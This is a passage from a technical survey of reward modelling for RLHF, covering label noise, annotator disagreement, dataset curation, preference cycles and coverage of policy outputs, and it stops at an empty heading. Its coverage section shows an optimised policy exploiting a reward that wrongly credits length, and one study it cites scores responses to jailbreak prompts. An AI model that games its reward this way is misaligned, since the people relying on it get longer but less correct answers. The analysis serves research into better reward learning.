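The flip rate is hard to learn from the labels alone. If 64% of labels favour one output, that could mean a true preference of 64% and no flips, a true preference of 73% and 20% flips, or complete agreement and 36% flips. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, allow the two directions of error to have different rates and both rates to vary from example to example. Their labels rate single outputs as good or bad, and the observed probability of a good rating is

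$$q(x) = \big(1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)\big)\,p(x) + \nu(x)$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the chance that a good output gets a bad rating and $\nu(x)$ the chance of the reverse. Setting both to $e$ gives the earlier formula. Their remedy is a small set of carefully checked labels. They train a second model to estimate the two error rates, so that the noisy labels, once corrected, look like the checked labels on similar examples. They then use the estimates in a corrected loss.

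A cheaper check is to have two people label the same sample of pairs. If each pair has one correct label and the annotators err independently with probability $e$, they agree with probability $a = (1-e)^2 + e^2$, so $2a - 1 = (1-2e)^2$, which is the value of a label measured in clean labels. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time, which implies a flip rate of 16% and makes each label worth 0.46 of a clean one. This method overestimates the value of a label if the annotators share a bias, because they will agree on the same mistakes, and underestimates it if they disagree because their values differ.

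Automated estimates need more caution. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, software that flags likely labelling errors, on several public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer, 6.1% of UltraFeedback, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a dataset built from Reddit discussions. If the SHP figure were correct, an SHP label would be worth about a five-hundredth of a clean one. But they counted 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, which has about 160,000 training pairs, so they seem to have rated each output separately. An answer can be better than one rival and worse than another, and a method that rates outputs one at a time could easily mistake this for noise.

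### Why accuracy can hide the damage

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) made an early attempt to compare preference datasets systematically. They trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets (HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, LMSYS and SafeRLHF) and measured effective sample size, noise invariance and information content. The models are small and old by current standards, but the findings on noise are still useful.

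Shen and colleagues measured effective sample size by how much a reward model improved with more of the same data. SafeRLHF gave the largest gains, with accuracy on held-out pairs rising by 2.4 to 4.7% for each doubling, depending on the model. The 7-billion-parameter models gained less from extra data than the smaller ones. On RewardBench, more data often made no difference and sometimes made results worse. In one comparison, training on 10,000 SafeRLHF pairs worked better than training on 140,000 HH-RLHF pairs. They recommend that anyone releasing a dataset report how much better a reward model performs when trained on all of it than on a random 10 to 25%.

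Researchers measured noise invariance by reversing a growing share of the training labels. Accuracy changed little until 30 to 40% of the labels were reversed. With 30% reversed, reward models kept 92 to 95% of their best accuracy on UltraFeedback and LMSYS, but a Llama 2 model kept only 79% on HH-RLHF. These percentages somewhat overstate how well the models held up, because guessing gives 50% accuracy. A model that starts at 70% accuracy and keeps 79% of it falls to 55%, which is close to chance.

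The flip formula explains most of this robustness. Accuracy depends only on which output gets the higher score, and that order stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped. Flips do shrink the gap between the scores. At a 30% flip rate, a preference of 73% becomes 59%, and the reward model should still pick the right output if it has enough data. Shen and colleagues observed this shrinkage when they added noise and predicted probabilities bunched around 50%. Predictions from models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS bunched faster than the others, which they took as a possible sign that HH-RLHF was already noisy. Policy training uses the gaps as well as the order, so a reward model can pass an accuracy test and still give the policy a weak and distorted signal.

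Shen and colleagues measured information content by how different the two outputs in a pair were. They trained on pairs whose text embeddings had a cosine similarity below 0.8 and compared the results with those from random samples of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter model but made little difference to the larger ones.

### Labelling more pairs or labelling pairs more often

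*Clean or Annotate* (2021) notes that people often try to improve labels by having several annotators judge each example and taking the majority vote. Whether this is worth the money depends on how else the labels could be used. Suppose each pair has one correct label, annotators independently get 20% of labels wrong, and the budget is 10,000 labels.

Spending one label on each of 10,000 pairs buys the equivalent of $10{,}000 \times 0.6^2 = 3{,}600$ clean pairs. Spending three on each pair covers only 3,333. The majority is wrong when two or three of the annotators err, which happens with probability

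$$3(0.2)^2(0.8) + (0.2)^3 = 0.104$$

The labels are now about half as likely to be wrong, but their total value is only $3{,}333 \times (1 - 0.208)^2$, or about 2,090 clean pairs. The first two annotators disagree on 32% of pairs, so asking a third only when they disagree saves some labels and raises the value to about 2,700, still well below 3,600.

If new pairs cost nothing, single labels beat a majority of three at every flip rate, because tripling the labels on a pair never multiplies its value by more than 2.25. Repetition pays only when the pairs themselves are expensive. Let a pair cost as much to make as $c$ labels. A single-labelled pair then gives 0.36 clean pairs for a cost of $c+1$, and a triple-labelled pair gives 0.627 for a cost of $c+3$. Triple labelling wins when

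$$\frac{0.627}{c+3} > \frac{0.36}{c+1}$$

which means when $c$ is above about 1.7. If a pair costs 5 labels to make, the same total budget buys 784 clean pairs with triple labelling and 600 without. The threshold is higher for more reliable annotators, at about 4.1 labels for a 10% flip rate.

Generating two answers with a language model costs much less than paying a person to read them, so single labels are often the better choice for training, and this seems to be the usual practice. The dataset MultiPref has four labels per pair, but *ResponseRank* (2025) used one at random from each pair to simulate typical RLHF data. A smaller set with repeated labels is still useful for measuring how much annotators agree and as a more reliable test set. Getting an accurate preference probability for every pair would be impractical. In *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better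 for Reward Model*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate that it takes 97 labels to estimate an evenly split preference to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence.

### When difficult pairs get worse labels

Real labeling mistakes are more common on some pairs than on others. In one pair from *CleanRM*, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM, and one answer changes the time to 2 PM. Hardly anyone would prefer that answer. In another pair, one answer gives practical help and the other gives reassurance, and the labels are much less predictable. *Hybrid Preferences*, from the Allen Institute for AI, adds that annotators make mistakes on complex examples and on subjects outside their expertise. It proposes sending some pairs to people and others to language models, since each does better on different material.

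Lin and colleagues tested how labels vary with difficulty by having GPT-4 judge 512 HH-RLHF pairs 12 times each. They sorted the pairs by the gap between the scores a reward model gave the two outputs. In the fifth with the smallest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on fewer than 40% of pairs, and it agreed with the human labels less than half the time. Its verdicts were consistent on more than half the pairs in the fifth with the largest gaps, where agreement with the human labels rose to 83%. When Lin and colleagues trained reward models only on pairs with larger gaps, the better labels could make up for the lost data, and policies trained against those models also did better.

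*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the best pairs to label are those with small predicted gaps. However, its labels came from a synthetic oracle, so close pairs were no harder to label than easy ones. The two results are compatible, because correct labels on close pairs can teach the reward model the most, but hurried annotators are also most likely to get those pairs wrong. Dropping close pairs makes sense when better labels are unavailable. If experts or reliable tools are available, they are probably most useful for labeling close pairs.

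### Better human labels in the HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference dataset is an example of careful human annotation. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues asked three to five annotators to compare each pair of responses on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better" in either direction, with no option for a tie. They kept the three most similar ratings and averaged them. They dropped the 10% of tasks on which even those ratings were more than two points apart, and the 22% of samples whose average rounded to zero, which left 7,118 pairs.

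Agreement between annotators, measured by weighted Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), rose from 0.489 in the raw ratings to 0.878 after filtering. Much of that rise was inevitable. If five people guess at random between two options, at least three must agree, so keeping the three most similar answers always produces perfect agreement. The performance of the trained reward models is better evidence of label quality. Wang and colleagues cite earlier results on RewardBench's Chat-Hard category, where Llama 3 70B models trained on HH-RLHF, Open Assistant or the original HelpSteer scored no more than 60%, while one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so labels may not explain the whole difference.

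In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to 40,476 samples and recruited specialists. Annotators of science questions needed a relevant degree, those judging code needed experience as software engineers, and those judging responses in languages other than English needed to be fluent. Each annotator wrote a short justification and could search the web but not use language models. With the same 70-billion-parameter base model, the best reward models trained on the new data scored 82.4 on RM-Bench and 73.7 on JudgeBench, compared with 77.3 and 68.6 for HelpSteer2-Preference. The new dataset is more than four times as large, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of label quality from the effect of dataset size.

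High agreement didn't remove bias toward longer answers. The reward model trained on the English subsets picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the model trained on the multilingual subset, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Yet the policy trained with the English reward model scored 87.0 on Arena Hard, while the one trained with the multilingual reward model scored 69.8. The policies also trained on different prompts, and the Arena Hard judge may have favoured longer answers too, so it is hard to say how much the bias mattered.

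Whether a label counts as an error can also depend on the test. Wang and colleagues told their code annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, but correct code scores well on RM-Bench regardless of style. A reward model trained only on these annotators' labels scored 65.5 on the benchmark's code questions, while one trained only on science labels scored 68.5. The code annotators had followed their instructions, so checking their work more strictly would not have raised the score.

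### Human and AI curation in Skywork-Reward-V2

Repairing existing labels can be cheaper than collecting new ones. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and cut them to 26 million. More than 99% of the pairs contain text written by language models. The study also appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 as *Human-AI Curation Synergy*.

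The first stage used both people and language models on about a million pairs. Language models described each pair by task, objectivity, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. Human annotators then checked labels under a detailed protocol to produce the gold labels. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and could consult language models, but the final judgement had to be their own. Language models labelled a larger silver set, with up to eight similar gold examples in the prompt.

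Liu and colleagues trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for new pairs resembling those it got wrong. They retrieved up to eight pairs for each error. For correct predictions, they retrieved fewer as the model's confidence increased. They labelled the new pairs and repeated the process for eight rounds. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, or roughly 100,000 in total, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70 each.

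The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs without further human labelling. Language models judged a pair again only if the best reward model from the first stage disagreed with its existing label. The team also trained a separate reward model on the gold labels alone, and kept a pair only if its original label agreed with this gold reward model and with either the language-model judges or the best first-stage model.

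The team used the remaining 26 million pairs to train eight Bradley–Terry reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the 0.6-billion model scored 70.9, the 1.7-billion model 75.2 and the best 8-billion model 85.8. The best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 73.8. An experimental 8-billion model, also trained on discarded pairs with their labels reversed, reached 88.6. The gains don't come only from newer base models, since a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters scored 74.0 when trained on the curated data, compared with 65.8 for another team's reward model of the same size and family.

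An ablation on an earlier pool of 16 million pairs helps separate quantity from curation. These are average benchmark scores at several points in the first stage:

| Point in the process | Original labels | Filtered | Filtered, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | Filtered without human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed data | 70.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Round 1 | 70.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
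| Round 4 | 71.0 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 |

Eight rounds of extra data raised the score by 2.2 points with the original labels and by 8 points after filtering. At round 8, training on the filtered data gave a score 6.8 points higher than training on the unfiltered data, despite using fewer pairs. Reversing rejected labels added another 4 points, but it also returned pairs to the training set, so that gain reflects both better labels and more data. In the second stage, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve on the seed model, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the pool, beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

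Human involvement helped, but mostly when annotators had more information and tools. In a separate test on the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. In another test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the seed model by 0.4 points, which is within the differences of up to 0.6 between the batches of data in that test. Adding the written descriptions raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol with search and other tools raised it to 3.2. This fits the earlier arithmetic, since unaided annotators make mistakes on hard questions, and giving them the means to check an answer lowers the error rate on those pairs.

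The benefits carried over to policy training. Liu and colleagues started reinforcement learning from a Llama 3.1 8B policy that averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks. Training with their older 8-billion-parameter reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while training with the new one raised it to 40.9.

### What filtering may throw away

Keeping only the labels that match a model's predictions risks discarding good data. A label may differ from the prediction because it is a mistake, because the question is too hard for the model, or because the annotator held a minority view. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some discarded pairs may be valid and useful, and that their protocol, which gives annotators criteria for each pair, may not fully capture minority preferences. Their annotators gave priority to objective and uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide.

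Liu and colleagues reply by checking the filter against human judgement. People agreed with the original label on 86% of a sample of pairs that the filter kept, and with the reversed label on 92% of those that it flipped. With two older reward models as the filter, the figures were 71% and 60%. This is good evidence that the filter corrects far more labels than it spoils. The results also ease the worry about difficult pairs. On RM-Bench's hard questions, where the wrong answer has the more attractive style, the best 8-billion-parameter model trained on the 26 million pairs scored 86.5, compared with 54.0 for the earlier 70-billion model. The first stage also searched for pairs like those the reward model got wrong.

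The check is much less useful for minority preferences, because a filter that removed all of them would still agree with most people. Suppose 70% of users prefer answer A and 30% prefer B. A reward model trained on unfiltered labels would score A higher by log(70/30), or about 0.85 points. If a filter deletes or reverses every vote for B, the labels become unanimous, and widening the gap always lowers the training loss. Majority voting has the same effect. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that reward models favor one answer about as strongly on contested pairs as on pairs where annotators agree.

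Liu and colleagues have a practical reason for removing conflicting labels. In early experiments, which they describe as under-studied, reward models trained on a mixture of opposite preferences tended to rely on superficial features such as formatting. Describing the intended preference for each pair helped avoid this, which suggests that some conflicting labels could stay in the data if the model's input specified whose judgement, or which criteria, each label reflected.

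## When annotators disagree

Two careful annotators can give opposite labels because they want different things. *Diverging Preferences* examined the individual labels in two datasets and found clear disagreement on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers then read a sample of these pairs to look for causes. The most common was length, which played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer gave 356 words of advice and the other took 53 words to say that it depends on the person. Errors in the answers, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. The samples were small and the researchers inferred annotators' reasons without asking them, but random label flips describe most of these cases poorly.

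*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Bradley–Terry reward can express disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two scores. If two thirds of labels favour A over B, everyone may lean slightly towards A, or two thirds of people may always want A and the rest always want B. The reward is the same in both cases, but in the second, a policy that always produces A fails a third of its users.

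### How pooled preferences form a cycle

Pooling can also produce preferences that no set of scores fits, even if every annotator is consistent. Take three equally large groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each preference has a two-thirds majority, so the majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. Each majority has log-odds of log 2, so the log-odds around the cycle add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08, whereas score gaps around any cycle add up to zero.

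*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, leaving ties aside, some scalar reward agrees with the majority on every pair exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If all mixtures of the six possible rankings of three responses are equally likely, about 6% of mixtures produce a cycle. As the number of responses grows, the chance of at least one cycle approaches certainty under the paper's model of randomly drawn rankings. A single cycle among three bad responses is enough, so this result is weaker than it may sound.

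It is harder to say how often cycles occur in real preference data for language models. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its method on cycles, but it constructs them from the UltraFeedback dataset by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness.

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how, when preferences form a cycle, the fitted reward depends heavily on which pairs people compared. For example, two thirds of people might prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. If all three pairs are compared equally often, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. If nobody compares A with C, the best fit puts A log 2 above B and B log 2 above C, so it predicts that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only a third do.

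### Embedding loss and agreement cost

A reward model may not notice a cycle if its features can't tell the responses apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, build a theory around this. Let $\bar p$ be the share of annotators' choices that favour $y$ over $y'$, and let $\phi$ be the features the reward model computes. Some pairs look identical through $\phi$, and $\tilde p_\phi$ is the average of $\bar p$ over all pairs that look the same as $(y, y')$. If $L^*$ is the loss from predicting every $\bar p$ exactly, then any reward $r$ computed from $\phi$ has excess loss

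$$L(r) - L^* = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p_\phi)\big]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p_\phi \,\|\, \sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y')))\big]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

where $D(p\,\|\,q) = p\log\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}$ is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities.

The embedding loss comes from treating different responses as the same. The agreement cost is the remaining loss, which arises because the scores found in training, and perhaps any possible scores, fail to reproduce the averaged preferences. The split is exact because the reward must make the same prediction for all pairs that the embedding doesn't distinguish, so only their average preference affects how well it can do. The smallest possible sum of the two terms is a form of approximation error, measured against a target that a scalar reward may be unable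 to reach.

Dong and colleagues' own example is the cycle above, with every majority at 2/3. If the features separate all three responses, the embedding loss is zero. By symmetry, the best reward scores them equally and predicts 50% for each pair, which costs $D(2/3 \,\|\, 1/2)$, or 0.057 nats. Now suppose the features can't distinguish A from C. Two thirds of people prefer A to B but only one third prefer C to B, so the average preference between the merged response and B is exactly even. Equal scores now fit the averaged preferences perfectly, and the 0.057 nats have become embedding loss:

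| Nats per distinct pair | A and C merged | All three separate |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding loss | 0.057 | 0 |
| Agreement cost | 0 | 0.057 |
| Total excess loss | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Lower bound | 0.056 | 0.018 |

The last row uses the paper's main theorem, which gives a minimum for the excess loss:

$$L(r) - L^* \;\ge\; 2e_\phi + \frac{\ell_\delta^2}{2}\, \bar P_\phi^\delta, \qquad \ell_\delta = \log\frac{1+2\delta}{1-2\delta}$$

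Here $e_\phi$ is the average squared difference between $\bar p$ and $\tilde p_\phi$. The other term depends on $\bar P_\phi^\delta$, the chance that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority is at least $\delta$ from an even split, with less weight on cycles that contain lopsided preferences. Both the distinctions that a reward's features miss and the strong cycles they reveal add to its loss. The example uses $\delta = 1/6$. The bound falls by two thirds between the columns while the loss stays the same, so changes in the bound don't reliably indicate changes in the loss.

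### Can a richer representation be worse?

Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest representation can be worse than an intermediate one, because finer features reduce the embedding loss but reveal more cycles. Both effects are real, but together they can't raise the best attainable loss if the finer features contain all the information in the coarser ones. Any reward built on the coarse features can then be copied on the fine ones by ignoring the extra detail, which gives the same predictions and the same loss. With unlimited data and a score head that can compute any function of the features, the agreement cost can therefore rise by no more than the embedding loss falls.

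The lower bound doesn't contradict this. To show that cycles become more visible, Dong and colleagues prove that $\bar P_\phi^\delta$ is at least a constant minus $3e_\phi/\delta^2$. Substituting this into the theorem gives $e_\phi$ a coefficient of $2 - 3\ell_\delta^2/2\delta^2$, which is below −22 for every allowed $\delta$. The resulting bound is looser for coarse features and rises steadily as the features improve, with no minimum in between.

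A condition in the theorem can, however, produce a real rise. The bound covers only rewards that keep the gap between any two responses within the log-odds of $\tilde p_\phi$ for that pair. Dong and colleagues call this mild, but it can exclude the best reward. Suppose 90% of people prefer A to C, while A against B and B against C both split evenly. If the features separate all three, the condition forces A to have the same score as B and B the same score as C, so the reward can't express the strong preference for A over C. The lowest excess losses, per distinct pair, are:

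| Features | Rewards allowed | Excess loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| A and B merged | Any | 0.068 |
| All three separate | Any | 0.049 |
| All three separate | Only those meeting the condition | 0.123 |

Finer features help if the reward is free and hurt if it must meet the condition.

Dong and colleagues report intermediate optima in experiments on synthetic preferences and three real datasets: Jester (joke ratings), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human judgements of chatbot dialogues). For the real data, they computed features with pretrained sentence encoders. For each number of dimensions, they grouped items with the same features, fitted one score per group, and measured both parts of the loss. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

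Three explanations come to mind, but none fits the experiments as described. With limited data, a richer model can overfit and do worse on new comparisons, but the researchers fitted and scored each reward on the same full table of preferences, where overfitting wouldn't raise the loss. Every group had its own free score, so a restricted head isn't the cause either. The theorem's condition could produce the pattern, but the fitting procedure, as described, doesn't enforce that condition.

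That leaves the details of the fitting. The researchers used gradient descent with shrinking steps, which may have stopped further from the optimum when there were more scores to fit. On the synthetic data, where the groups were nested by design, the most likely cause seems to be this or sampling error in the estimates. For the real datasets, the researchers don't explain how they formed groups as the dimension changed. If the groups weren't nested, the copying argument doesn't apply and the loss could rise or fall. The DPO results are simpler to explain because the policy stayed fixed and the researchers averaged its implicit rewards within each group without refitting anything. A good check would be to start each finer fit from the coarser solution and see whether the optimum remains.

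So the experiments don't show that cycles make rich features harmful, though with few labels estimation error still can.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

A scalar reward has to settle disagreements somehow, and Bradley–Terry training does it by a rule that few people would choose deliberately. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but isn't part of the reward model's input. It could be the annotator's identity or the criterion they were applying. They prove that, if every pair of outputs is equally likely to come up and the model can give each output any score, training ranks outputs by their Borda count, the average probability of beating an output chosen at random:

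$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a, b)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of outputs, $p(a,b)$ the share of labels that favour $a$ over $b$, and $p(a,a)$ one half.

Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and −1 point to everyone else. Including it has an average benefit of $0.2 \times 10 - 0.8 \times 1 = 1.2$ points, yet 80% of labels favor leaving it out. This happens because comparisons record which answer each person prefers but not how much it matters to them.

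The Borda count can even reject an output that has both the highest average value and a majority over every rival. In a case that Siththaranjan and colleagues construct, A is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. B is worth 3 to 90% of people, including everyone who likes A, and 1 to the others. C is worth 2 to everyone. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, but B beats C by 90% to 10%:

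| Output | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| B | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A Bradley–Terry reward puts B about 0.15 above A. If C had never been in the data, A would have won.

No method can always determine from these comparisons alone which output annotators value more on average. Suppose half of annotators value B at 3 points more than A and half at 1 point less. The labels split evenly, and B is better on average. If the figures were instead 1 point more and 3 points less, the labels would still split evenly, but B would be worse on average. If hidden context adds the same kind of independent noise to every output, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value. The two rankings can differ when some outputs divide people more than others.

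Like voters under the Borda count, annotators can sometimes get a result they like better by misreporting their preferences.

### Rewards with a spread

One remedy is to have the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each output. In the simplest version, the model gives output $y$ a mean $r(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2 + s(y_2)^2}}\right)$$

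where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $s$ marks an output that divides people.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested distributional rewards on HH-RLHF, which mixes labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness. Prompts in the original data tend to reveal which criterion applied, so the team had GPT-3.5 relabel half the pairs by the other one. They then measured how often each reward model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving:

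| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Scalar | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Scalar | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, scored by its mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, scored by its 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution helped only when the team scored each answer by a pessimistic estimate, which penalises answers that do well on one criterion but badly on the other. The relabelling probably made the hidden context matter more than it does in ordinary data. The team also didn't train policies on these rewards.

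This method needs no extra labels, but comparisons alone give limited information about spread. Fang and colleagues note that doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. To fix this, they add two coarse labels per response, recording whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If 84% of people put a response above 0 and 50% put it above 1, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 1. In their experiments, the extra labels came from other reward models or language-model judges. Such labels are cheap, but applying a threshold to a single model's score gives little information about how much people differ.

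Repeated human labels are more direct. *Diverging Preferences* trained a mean-and-variance model on all three to five annotators' labels for each pair, including ties and preference strength. It measured how often a model ranked a contested pair as more contested than an agreed one, where guessing gives 50%. On MultiPref, the mean-and-variance model scored 62% and a Bradley–Terry model 46%, though both predicted preferences equally accurately. An earlier version of the method, which ignored ties and strength, scored 55% and predicted preferences much less accurately.

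Even with repeated labels, a normal distribution for each output can't reproduce a cycle, because the output with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead trains several scalar rewards, so that the share of rewards preferring each response matches the share of annotators who do. Three rewards, one for each group's ranking, fit the 2/3 cycle exactly. In general, the number of rewards needed for an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ grows at most in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$.

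The method doesn't require knowing who gave which label, but it needs several labels per pair to estimate the shares. It also can't identify the real groups, because different groups can produce the same shares. If half of people rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B.

### Separate rewards for groups

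Developers who record who gave each label can add the annotator's group to the reward model's input or train a model for each group. *PAFO* (2026) describes training first on everyone's comparisons, which tends to produce a model of the majority's preferences, and then continuing on the minority's comparisons alone. Each group needs enough data of its own. A model trained only on a group that supplies 10% of the labels has about 3.2 times the sampling error of one trained on the full dataset. Starting from the pooled model should reduce this error to the extent that the groups' preferences overlap.

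Narrower groups make the shortage worse, and Halpern and colleagues note that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. An alternative is to learn a few shared reward functions from everyone and describe each person by a set of weights on them. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does this, so a new annotator needs to provide only enough comparisons to fit the weights. By the earlier rule of $k/2n$, five weights and 50 comparisons give an estimation error of about 0.05 nats if some mixture of the shared functions describes the person well.

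Someone must still decide which reward to use for a given user, or how to combine the rewards. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that no such method can correct for unrepresentative feedback or for wrongly recorded groups.

### Predicting preferences between pairs

A pairwise preference model, which evaluates two responses together, can represent a cycle, but it provides no score to maximise. Nash learning from human feedback, which Liu and colleagues analyse, replaces the score with a game between two policies, each trained to produce responses that people prefer to the other's. In the 2/3 cycle, the solution is a policy that produces A, B and C a third of the time each. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' example, where Bradley–Terry training chose B, the solution is a policy that always produces A.

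Liu and colleagues prove that if one response beats every other by a majority, the game's only solution is to produce it every time, at least when the KL penalty is negligible. In the Pell Grant example, the chatbot would still leave the information out. A pairwise model fits the pooled preferences better but doesn't stop the majority from outvoting a minority.

Pairwise models don't need annotators' identities or repeated labels, but they have to learn more from the comparisons. For ten responses, a scalar reward model has to learn nine independent score differences, while a pairwise model has to learn 45 separate preference probabilities. In practice, shared features reduce how much both models have to learn and make the difference between them smaller. But a scalar model can infer the preference between A and C from comparisons of A with B and B with C, while a model that allows cycles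 has much less basis for that inference and may need people to compare A with C directly.

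## Which outputs the comparisons cover

Coverage is how well the labelled comparisons inform the reward on the outputs an optimised policy will produce. Suppose annotators compare 100,000 pairs of summaries, each pair for a different Reddit post, and every summary is about 30 words long. The dataset is large and its prompts are varied, but it doesn't show whether people would prefer 150-word summaries. If the reward model happens to score length highly, the policy will learn to write summaries of that length, and another 100,000 pairs of the same kind wouldn't correct the reward model.

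Coverage also depends on the policy. A fixed set of comparisons may cover the policy's outputs while it is close to the reference policy but not after long optimisation, so coverage can get worse during training.

### Correctness and length

Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of two features, correctness and length, and the true weights are (1, 0), so people care only about correctness. In every labelled pair, one answer is both one unit more correct and one unit longer than the other. The difference in their scores is then the sum of the two weights, so the labels can determine only that this sum is 1. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (−2, 3) all predict that people choose the more correct answer 73% of the time. Held-out pairs of the same kind can't distinguish between them either.

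A learner that picks the smallest weights will choose (0.5, 0.5) for correctness and length. Suppose the policy finds an answer that is less correct by 1 and longer by 3. The learned reward scores it $0.5 \times (-1) + 0.5 \times 3 = 1$ point higher, while the true reward scores it 1 point lower.

For linear rewards there is a formula for how uncertain such a gap is. Let $v$ be the difference between two outputs' feature lists, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $vv^\top$ over the $n$ labelled pairs. The uncertainty about the gap is proportional to

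$$u(v) = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

and when preferences are close to even, the standard error of the gap is about $2u(v)/\sqrt n$. The matrix $\Sigma$ records how features varied within pairs, and inverting it turns small variation into large uncertainty. If some combination of features never varied, as in the example, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the labels put no limit on the error.

Suppose 10% of the pairs now differ by one unit of length alone. Then

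$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1.0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 11.1 & -10 \\ -10 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

and enough data will identify both weights. But $u$ is 12.7 for the long, less correct answer and 1.05 for the common kind of pair, a ratio of about 12. Part of that ratio comes from the size of the difference, which is 3.2 units against 1.4, and the rest comes from thin data. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error on the bad answer's gap is about 0.8, so the learned reward would still rank it first about 11% of the time.

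The number of comparisons needed for a given precision grows with $u^2$, which makes it easy to compare ways of spending the same labelling budget:

| Pairs in the dataset | $u^2$, common pair | $u^2$, long and less correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| All differ in both features together | 1 | unlimited |
| 90% together, 10% length alone | 1.1 | 161 |
| 50% together, 50% length alone | 2 | 34 |
| 50% together, 50% long and less correct | 2 | 2 |

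Showing annotators the bad kind of answer works far better than adding more varied pairs and hoping the reward model generalizes to it. But it is hard to know in advance which answers the policy will learn to produce.

### When the best fit picks the wrong output

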